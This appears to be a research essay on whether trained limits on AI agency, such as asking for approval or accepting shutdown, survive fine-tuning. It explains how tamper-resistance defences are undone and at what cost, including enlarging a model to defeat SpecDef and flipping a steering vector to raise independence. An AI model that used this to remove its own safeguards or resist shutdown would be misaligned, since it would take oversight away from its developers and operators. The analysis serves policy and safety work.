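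Representation noising has a similar problem. It would have to scramble the model's activity on records of long projects without affecting its activity when the same error messages appear in short tasks. It might help to target only the activity that differs, such as what the model uses to track a plan over hundreds of actions. Nobody in these studies tried to isolate such activity. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether even data filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive hacking.

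TAR would be hard to use for limits on agency because of the attacks it has to simulate. Its inventors simulated supervised fine-tuning, but someone who wants an agent may also use reinforcement learning, which takes much more computing per step. The 9-billion-weight web-search agent described earlier needed about 15 GPU-hours for each step of reinforcement learning. At that rate, TAR's 48,000 simulated steps (750 rounds of 64) would take about 740,000 GPU-hours and cost around $1.5 million. A leading developer could afford this for a small model, but the cost would rise steeply for larger ones. Wang and colleagues mention one defence from 2026, Token Buncher, designed specifically against harmful reinforcement learning. Any defence of limits on agency would probably have to include something like it.

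The developer could protect only the model's habit of asking for approval instead of trying to block the skill. It could easily make pairs of examples that differ only where the model either asks or carries on. The overlap would matter less because the training could concentrate on that decision. But this would be much like protecting a refusal, where TAR achieved little. A scaffold could also still approve every request automatically.

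Accepting shutdown may be the most promising limit on agency to protect this way. A coding assistant never needs to resist being switched off to do useful work, so ordinary fine-tuning on software projects would rarely trigger the defence. The defence would still have to withstand an attacker better than TAR's protected refusals did, and anyone who controls the machine can choose not to shut the model down.

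## Is there a theoretical ceiling on resistance to fine-tuning?

There is a ceiling, because removing a limit from a model's weights never has to take more resources than training an equivalent model without it. A theorem from 2026 sets a much lower ceiling for defences that work by slowing training down, because an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model several times larger. Neither ceiling depends on what the limit is for, so both apply to limits on agency.

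### Why curvature slows training

Rosati and colleagues, whose relearning experiments showed that existing defences fail quickly, treat resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs to make the released weights do the forbidden task well. The defender wants this number to be as large as possible.

Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and the curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, the slope predicts the change in loss only over a short distance, so a long step overshoots the minimum and ends at a higher loss than it started from.

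Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½(100x² + y²). The curvature is 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. With step size η, each training step multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η is above 0.02, x grows in magnitude at every step and training breaks down. If η is 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 1 percent per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Raising the curvature in x slows progress in y because it forces a smaller step size. If that curvature were 10,000, η would have to be a hundred times smaller to have the same effect on x, and y would take about 46,000 steps.

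Better training methods build up momentum. The best guarantee for methods that use only gradients comes from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov and applies to bowl-shaped losses. After k steps, the loss is at most 2LD²/(k + 1)² above its minimum, where L is an upper limit on the curvature and D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Setting this equal to the error ε that the attacker will accept gives

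k = √(2LD²/ε) − 1.

With L at 50, D at 1 and ε at 0.01, that is 99 steps. With L at 5,000 it is 999, so a hundredfold rise in curvature gives about ten times as many steps. Real networks have bumpier losses. For these, Rosati and colleagues use a guarantee for ordinary gradient descent in which the number of steps grows with the square of L.

These formulas give a number of steps that is enough for fine-tuning, but they don't show that fewer would fail. No gradient-only method can beat Nesterov's rate on the worst bowl-shaped loss, but a particular model may be much easier to train than the worst case. In the experiments, a modest rise in curvature sometimes even made fine-tuning faster. A developer therefore can't calculate a guaranteed delay from L and has to test how much fine-tuning is delayed.

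According to the formula, increasing D should also help, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks, and attempts to move it further away have not worked well. Trapping the attacker's model in a poor local minimum is no easier, because such minima are rare and hard to find, and random noise in training can move a model out of them. The remaining option is to change the curvature.

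### SpecDef

A developer can raise the curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. If the developer changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, their product is still 1, but adding 0.001 to b now doubles the output.

SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues' method, does something similar to whole grids of weights. In a few layers, it multiplies each grid's strongest effects by a large factor, α, and adds another layer that cancels the change. The method requires no training, and it took under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights.

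They tried SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had already unlearned hazardous biology. Without it, fine-tuning brought the quiz score above 60 percent in 20 to 120 steps. With SpecDef's α set to 10,000, every attempt ruined the model within about ten steps, and the score stayed no better than guessing. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on general tests by at most one point, even with α at a billion. Three training methods designed to cope with high curvature also failed once α was large enough.

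Refusals were harder to protect. With α at 10,000, some attempts to remove them still succeeded, and it took an α of a million to stop every attempt.

SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning, so unlike TAR, it needs no examples of what to block. It could therefore help preserve limits on agency, for example by stopping a company from accidentally weakening the coding model's habit of asking for approval. But the company couldn't fine-tune the model on its own code at all.

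### What it costs to get around SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues recommend such methods for preventing accidents but not for stopping attackers, and they support this with a proof. They assume that the network's inputs are limited in size and that the fixed operations between its grids of weights don't amplify signals much or bend sharply. These assumptions are roughly true of standard models, and they imply that only the weights can raise the curvature without limit.

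They then show that an attacker who knows this can reverse it. Let M be the largest factor by which any grid of weights stretches its input. A model about k times as large can give the same answers with no factor above

M^(1/k).

Doubling the model's size reduces M from a million to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. The resources the attacker needs grow only with the logarithm of M, so each zero the defender adds to M increases them by the same modest amount.

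They tested the full attack on a chat model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Restoring fast training required a model about four times as large when α was 100,000, six times at a million, and ten times at ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. On the 8-billion-weight model, they had enough computing power to test only one layer.

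Training the coding model for long projects would cost about $40,000 at ideal rates, assuming the largest amount of training considered earlier. If SpecDef made each step 2.8 times as slow, as in the small model, the cost would be about $110,000. If SpecDef's effect grew with the model's size and raised the original cost tenfold, the total would be $400,000. Either increase would deter most individuals, but probably not a company or a state.

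### Defences outside the theorem

The theorem covers defences that raise curvature through the weights. Rosati and colleagues extend its conclusion to any method that works by slowing convergence. This goes slightly further than the proof, which rules out unlimited curvature from other sources but not a fixed slowdown from them, which could still be useful. Existing defences such as TAR appear to flatten the loss around harmful examples rather than raise curvature, and Rosati and colleagues found that kind of protection even easier to undo.

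A developer can also make each step of fine-tuning require more memory or computation. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, does this by replacing parts of the network with long chains of thin layers that compute nearly the same thing. A running model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but training needs them again to calculate gradients, so the added layers leave far more intermediate results to store or recalculate.

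On a model with 0.6 billion weights, the attacker needed 4.8 times as much text to reach the same quality and a third more computing per token, which comes to 6.4 times as much computing overall. The lock also lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3 to 36.8 percent. An attacker can convert the chains back into ordinary layers with roughly as much computing as it took to make the lock. One person with the weights could do this and share the result with everyone else.

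*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* came from leaving knowledge out of pretraining. That approach had also seemed to escape the theorem, since fast training can't supply facts that the attacker doesn't have. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models so that the answers stayed the same but training went faster or slower, then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on hazardous biology questions.

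| Version | Score on the training questions | Score on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. The last column supports this less clearly, because the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on new questions. With only three runs per version, that gap could be chance. The models also only had to learn to answer a quiz, which is easier than learning a field. Still, these results weaken what had been the best evidence for filtering.

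They also show that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single training step. Suppose the correct answer to any input x is x, and the model answers ax, where a is 0. The model always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the task, but one step can change a to 1. This matters for agency because a coding model that never learned to do long projects already has the skills for the short tasks within them, and might need only a small change to combine those skills. So far, the evidence from Nemotron 3.5 Super suggests that a small change is not enough, since the model still failed most long tasks after a great deal of training.

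A more radical option is to never let anyone hold a complete set of weights. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), different participants run different parts of the model, and the parts are altered so that pieces from different versions don't fit together. Repairing a mismatched model with about a billion weights took roughly 60 percent of the computing needed to train it from scratch. This could protect against theft, but it doesn't help a developer that wants people to download its model.

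### The cost of starting again

Whatever the defence, Sakamoto and colleagues point out, it can't withstand an attacker who can afford to pretrain an equivalent model, or to distil one from the protected model's answers. The new model has no lock, so the holder can then train it as an agent in the usual way. In symbols,

C(undo) ≤ min[C(pretrain), C(distil)] + C(agent training).

Tests have covered only a small part of the range below this ceiling. By the 6ND rule, training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or about $32,000 at the ideal rates used earlier. On the same basis, the longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues cost about 1/1,800 of that, or less than $20 each. The earlier figure of $70 is higher because it uses the attacks' actual running time, which was longer than the ideal. Training from scratch would probably cost a thief more than it cost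 the developer, because the thief lacks the developer's data and expertise.

For a model of fixed ability, the ceiling falls over time. The clearest figures are for running costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of getting correct answers fell 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. Training costs needn't fall at the same rate, but both tend to fall when a smaller model can do the work of a larger one. If training costs fell threefold each year, the computing needed to train a model as capable as GLM-4.5 would fall from roughly $6 million to $2 million after one year and about $220,000 after three. A defence that cost $1 million to break would then give no protection, because training an equivalent model from scratch would be cheaper.

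The ceiling could drop even sooner to the effort of downloading a comparable open model. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. The comparison uses general benchmarks, so the lag could be longer for agents that handle long projects.

But matching the newest models is getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Only part of that goes into training any one model. The ceiling on how well a new frontier model's limits can resist fine-tuning therefore starts very high and falls as others catch up.

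### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

The bounds on training speed don't explain why some changes are much easier to reverse than others. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that the difference depends on how much data is behind each change. They treat a language model as a compression program, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, so it compresses the largest body of data best.

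Let |D₁| be the amount of pretraining data and |D₂| the much smaller amount of safety training data. Under their assumptions about how the data are distributed, a little further training on something else worsens the model's fit to the safety data about

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further, and call the effect elasticity.

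In one of their experiments, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. Training a later snapshot to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.242 against 0.244, and the earlier snapshots may have written more predictable text.

A second, more convincing experiment fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but got worse faster and ended up less safe than the others, so their higher starting point alone can't explain the faster decline. The early drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the theory to identify the new examples most likely to trigger the return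 to pretrained behavior, which are those that differ most from what the safety-trained model would have written.

### Is agency easier to remove if the model learned it late?

The elasticity theorem predicts that whatever a model learned from little data will fade first. Agent training uses less data than pretraining, so the theorem seems to predict that its effects will fade before those of pretraining. Agent training also comes later, but the order plays no part in the prediction because the theorem treats the model as if it had learned all its data together.

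Agent training also now uses a lot of data. Compared with GLM-4.5's 23 trillion tokens of pretraining, the 380 billion tokens in NVIDIA's largest run would give a k of only about 60. Training in a limit afterwards would probably take far less data, so on this theory further training would wear away the limit before it wore away the agency. But drifting back towards its pretrained state wouldn't by itself make a model an agent, since a pretrained model only continues text.

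Experiments that vary the order of training data give mixed results. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in models with 135 million to 1 billion weights, mixing a small amount of the later training data into pretraining helped skills survive further fine-tuning. This suggests early learning lasts longer even when there is little of it. But in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), some models almost completely forgot the first kind of data they learned in order to fit later data.

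A model that stops using an early skill may still keep much of what it learned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models relearned a forgotten first language faster than models that had never heard it. Removing the earliest layers eliminated this advantage.

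Skills learned late can also return quickly. When Rosati and colleagues taught a small model a task at different points in its training, the model tended to recover the task faster if it had been taught later. However, they didn't try to make the model unlearn the task, and the invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment were easier to erase than facts from pretraining.

If the same holds for agency, a developer could probably suppress it no matter when the model learned it, but would struggle to erase what came from pretraining. Even a checkpoint from before the agent training would still contain that part.

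## What can a rule on AI autonomy rely on once weights may change hands?

A rule on AI autonomy can rely on a limit trained into the weights only for as much fine-tuning as testers have tried against it, and developers rarely publish such tests. Limits outside the weights don't depend on training, but someone with a complete, readable copy of the weights can ignore most of them. Rules about who may hold a model and how companies may operate it are therefore probably easier to enforce than rules about how the model behaves.

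### What an inspector can see

Suppose a law requires a coding assistant to ask for approval at least once an hour. An inspector gives it 100 long jobs, and it passes because it stops to ask in every one. That result is correct for the model as released, but the inspector can't tell from it whether the developer trained the model to ask, hid its skill at long projects, or never taught it that skill. Someone who has the weights might undo the trained habit for a few dollars, but might have to spend tens of thousands to teach the missing skill.

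More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a holder could still change the model the inspector tested. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced holder could get out of it through fine-tuning. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

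Let R be the model's score on long jobs as released, and S(b) the best score that anyone could reach by spending a budget b on altering it. Testers who spend the same budget reach some score T(b), and

R ≤ T(b) ≤ S(b).

The inspector measured R, but the public is exposed to S(b). Tse and colleagues say simulated attacks give an upper bound on what a holder could do. I think this claims too much, because testers may miss the best attack. RepNoise looked resistant until other researchers reran an attack on it with the training data in a different order. A regulator should therefore leave a margin between T(b) and the most autonomy the rule allows.

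### What a test after fine-tuning needs

Testers need the weights and permission to change them. They also need to try several attacks, since a defence that withstands one may fail against another. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantisation (storing them less precisely), merging with another model, and distillation among the changes that can weaken a model's safety. Researchers don't yet know which attacks a test has to include, and trying them all would take too much computing.

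The budget depends on which attackers the rule is meant to cover. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like the original developer's. A single professional team can remove a limit and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so the budget should not be based on the typical holder, who may never fine-tune anything.

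The budget should also allow for falling prices, because nobody can take back the weights when an attack gets cheaper. If training costs fell by two-thirds each year, $40,000 would buy as much training in three years as about $1.1 million buys now. Testers would have to spend that larger sum today to learn what an attacker with $40,000 could do by then.

Reporting results at several budgets would be better than giving a pass or fail at one, which would hide a lot. The experiments on Nemotron 3.5 Super give an idea of how this would look, with scores on long engineering tasks after different amounts of training. A regulator could tell from those scores that the model was still a poor agent for long projects but was improving with more training.

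Such a test leaves the testers with a copy of the model without the trained limit on its agency. They would have to delete it or guard it at least as closely as the original.

### Has anyone run one?

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported what happened when its own researchers fine-tuned its model, gpt-oss, for harm. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release with such a test, though they note that other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

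It is hard to tell whether the 2026 releases have changed this. In July the American company Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling. The company says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it conducts "robust safety testing" and studies whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the document describing the model much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Z.ai had outside security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights in August, according to Tse and colleagues.

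Readers can't tell from phrases like "safety testing" whether anyone fine-tuned the model first. Tse and colleagues cited OpenAI's study from the year before as an example of researchers adapting an open-weight model for misuse to measure the risk. That study may still be the only one of its kind for a frontier release.

### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on these risks, already contains most of the ingredients of a test after fine-tuning:

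- Developers who sign the code agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and the code names fine-tuning as one way to do so.
- Their safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model.
- Testers get suitable access, which can include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.
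- Independent outsiders also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find qualified testers.

The code also lists the abilities to operate autonomously and to plan far ahead as possible sources of systemic risk, and signatories must consider loss of control, one of its four specified risks.

However, the code sets no budget for the attack, no minimum number of methods and no maximum level of autonomy. Each developer defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. One company could spend $1,000 trying to remove a limit on agency and another $1 million, and both could report that the limit survived. The chapter requires a "state-of-the-art" effort, which gives officials grounds to object to a weak test, but they would have to argue it case by case.

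Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request access to a model for testing, require further safeguards, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to recall a model, but a recall wouldn't affect copies that others have already downloaded.

Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model to be among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token, and Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that comes to

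6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the threshold. GLM-4.5, at about 4.4 × 10²⁴, is under half of it, although it was already a capable agent. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced ones.

The larger gap concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Inkling, that would be fine-tuning on about 15 trillion tokens. The largest amount of agent training considered earlier, 380 billion tokens, is less than 1 percent of Inkling's original training. A company could therefore remove a limit on agency, train the model to handle longer projects, and stay far below the threshold.

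The Commission chose a high computing threshold to spare businesses that make small changes, which is reasonable for most fine-tuning. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, reports cases where institutions fine-tuned open-weight models and quickly changed their capabilities in material ways, even without much data. For limits on agency, a better test would be whether the fine-tuning had removed a safeguard that the developer relied on. The Commission could make this change without a new law, because the guidelines aren't legally binding.

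### The open-weight framework

Tse and colleagues' framework is voluntary too, but it deals more directly with weights that have left the developer's control. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green-zone model if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model itself and for versions that others have fine-tuned or stripped of safeguards. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or gradual release, and the developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

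They also argue that open-weight models should reach a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than closed ones, because the developer can't monitor use or close accounts after release. The main safeguard left is safety training, which is so easy to remove that a developer should rely very little on a trained limit on agency when choosing the zone.

But they leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission matters for limits on agency, which are largely meant to prevent loss of control. The agent-training experiments by Hahm and colleagues are some evidence that people who hold the weights can weaken a safeguard without meaning to, but they are not evidence that anyone has lost control of an open-weight model.

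Z.ai's gradual release of GLM-5.3 shows the framework's benefits and limits. Early access gave the security partners time to find problems, but it did nothing to make the model's refusals harder to remove, and the start-up Abliteration was soon selling a version without them.

### Ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to limit agency directly. They propose a maximum level of agency for all AI systems, similar to an emission standard, and would prohibit further development or deployment beyond it. Sensitive fields would have lower limits. Before release, developers would have to show that a system stays within its limit under adversarial conditions. Insurers would charge more for systems with more agency.

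The proposal depends on their untested method for adjusting agency while the model runs. If h is the model's internal activity and v is the direction in it that corresponds to, say, independence, software would replace h with

h + αv,

and adjust α until the measured level of independence reached its target. Boddy and Joseph expect this to be harder for a deceptive model to defeat than a check on its outputs. That may be true, but a holder could not only switch the adjustment off but also reverse the sign of α and turn the independence up. If the method worked well, publishing v along with the weights would give holders a convenient way to increase agency.

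A regulator would also have to decide which version of the model the ceiling applies to. If it applied to the model as released, a developer could comply by training in a habit of asking, which anyone holding the weights could remove. Many models that are not agents now would exceed a ceiling that applied after fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B, for example, was a weak coding agent until fine-tuning that cost less than $10,000 roughly doubled its score. Prohibiting every model with that potential would in practice limit general ability, whereas Boddy and Joseph set out to separate agency from intelligence.

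The problem is smaller for very long projects, because cheap fine-tuning doesn't yet produce agents that can reliably complete them. A ceiling set at that project length could still distinguish between models that are equally good at short tasks, but it would need frequent revision as training methods improved.

Ceilings on autonomy seem more workable as rules for operators. A hospital that uses an AI agent can lose its licence, buys insurance and must let inspectors in. A regulator could check the hospital's whole system, including the scaffold and the approval steps, and require it to report any fine-tuning. This would also deal with companies that remove a limit by accident, but not with someone who steals the weights.

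### Guarding the weights and releasing them slowly

The oldest limit that doesn't depend on training is to keep others from getting the weights. A thief has to get past access controls, monitoring and staff checks, or recruit an insider. These measures are in everyday use, but no developer is known to have reached the security level RAND defined for stopping the most capable states.

Signatories of the European code must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The code describes such a group as roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Developers need to plan for state attackers only if they expect them.

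The code also allows developers to strengthen security in stages as a model's capabilities grow. Anthropic's policy is similar. Tying security to capability is sensible, but when a developer assesses a model with limited agency, it has to count the agency a thief could restore. Otherwise the limit would seem to justify weaker security, even though a thief could remove the limit after stealing the weights.

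The code exempts developers from protecting a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, and the comparison applies to a single version of each. If the developer of the coding model compared only the limited version, it might find that a public model was better at long projects and conclude that it could relax its security. A regulator could close this loophole by requiring developers to compare models after fine-tuning.

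Staged release is equally practical, and some developers already use it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines held back the weights of a smaller version of Inkling until it had finished testing. Getting the weights before release would still require stealing them, but anyone willing to wait can download them afterward.

The waiting period could be especially useful for limits on agency. Before publishing the weights, the developer could let customers fine-tune the model on its servers and see whether the habit of asking survives. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer should avoid restricting the training data, since the aim is to see realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. If fine-tuning on ordinary company data removed the habit within a week, the developer would know not to rely on it.

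### Keeping a piece back

In a split deployment, the user's machine runs most of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can therefore shut the model off, and the server can also track how long a job has been running and refuse to continue it. Someone who holds only the user's layers would have to reconstruct the missing ones, or train replacements that imitate them, to run the model without the server.

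Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a model if it is small. Researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as the model and the share held back grow, and most work on split models has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices. Splitting a model also slows it down, because the two machines have to communicate for every token. If each exchange took a twentieth of a second, communication would add about 83 minutes to a job that produced 100,000 tokens. A thief who broke into the developer's systems might find both parts, so splitting the model protects mainly against people who download the user's part.

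Encryption makes a copied weight file useless to a thief who lacks the key. Signatories of the European code agree to encrypt stored weights with a key of at least 256 bits, which is far too long to guess, and to keep the key in a dedicated chip. The technology is mature, but an ordinary processor needs readable weights to run a model, so a thief can try to steal the key or capture the weights while they are in use.

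Confidential computing is meant to close that gap by decrypting the weights only inside a part of the processor that other software on the machine can't read. The code calls for it "as appropriate". If it worked on a customer's machine, the customer could use the coding model but not fine-tune it, so the trained limit would not have to survive fine-tuning. According to Tse and colleagues, no one has yet demonstrated this protection for open-weight releases at the scale of frontier models.

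Homomorphic encryption goes further and lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model that only the developer can prepare inputs for, so every use would go through the developer. A thief would have to break the encryption or steal the developer's key. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Inkling has about ten thousand times as many or more.

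Another option is hardware locking, in which a secure chip runs only models certified for that chip. Changing even one weight changes the file's digital fingerprint, so the chip could reject a fine-tuned version. To get around this, someone holding the weights would have to defeat the chip's security or, if the weights were readable, move them to an ordinary chip. The lock therefore works only if the weights are encrypted or nearly all powerful chips make the same check. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications at best, partly because it needs specialised equipment that many developers can't afford.

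A trained limit on agency can be compared to the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, called permissive action links. The locks keep someone who seizes a weapon from setting it off without the code, which gives the owner time to get it back. But the nuclear material is still inside, so a group with enough time and expertise might take the weapon apart and use the material in another one. A trained limit has the same weakness, because the useful abilities are still in the weights. Someone who holds the weights also has an advantage over someone with a stolen weapon, because they can make a fresh copy before each attempt to remove the limit, and nobody can recover every copy. Encrypted weights would be better protected than the weapon in one respect, because a thief without the key couldn't extract anything usable from them.

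### Does it matter if equal models are already public?

A fragile limit on a weaker model arguably matters little, because someone who wants an unrestricted agent can already download one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that open release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises or lowers risk compared with existing alternatives. Open alternatives also improve quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which an update brought close to the best closed models again shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead in 2025.

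This argument seems right to me when the holder is malicious and the model trails the best open ones. Anyone who can retrain the coding model could more easily download GLM-5.3, so spending heavily to make the coding model's limit more durable would achieve little against them.

The argument is much weaker for a stolen frontier model, which by definition no public model can match. It also doesn't apply to accidents. A company that buys the coding model because it asks before acting is worse off if fine-tuning removes that behavior, even if many other agents are available online.

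Small increases can also add up. If each of 20 releases raised the risk by 3 percent over the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor, but the total risk would rise by about 80 percent (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8). For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend, though they otherwise recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier.

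Finally, the comparison has to be fair. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing alternatives. Suppose that, as released, the coding model completes fewer long projects than GLM-5.3, but that it would complete more if $10,000 were spent fine-tuning each model. Comparing the released versions would suggest that publishing the coding model adds no risk, although someone with the weights and $10,000 could turn it into the better agent.
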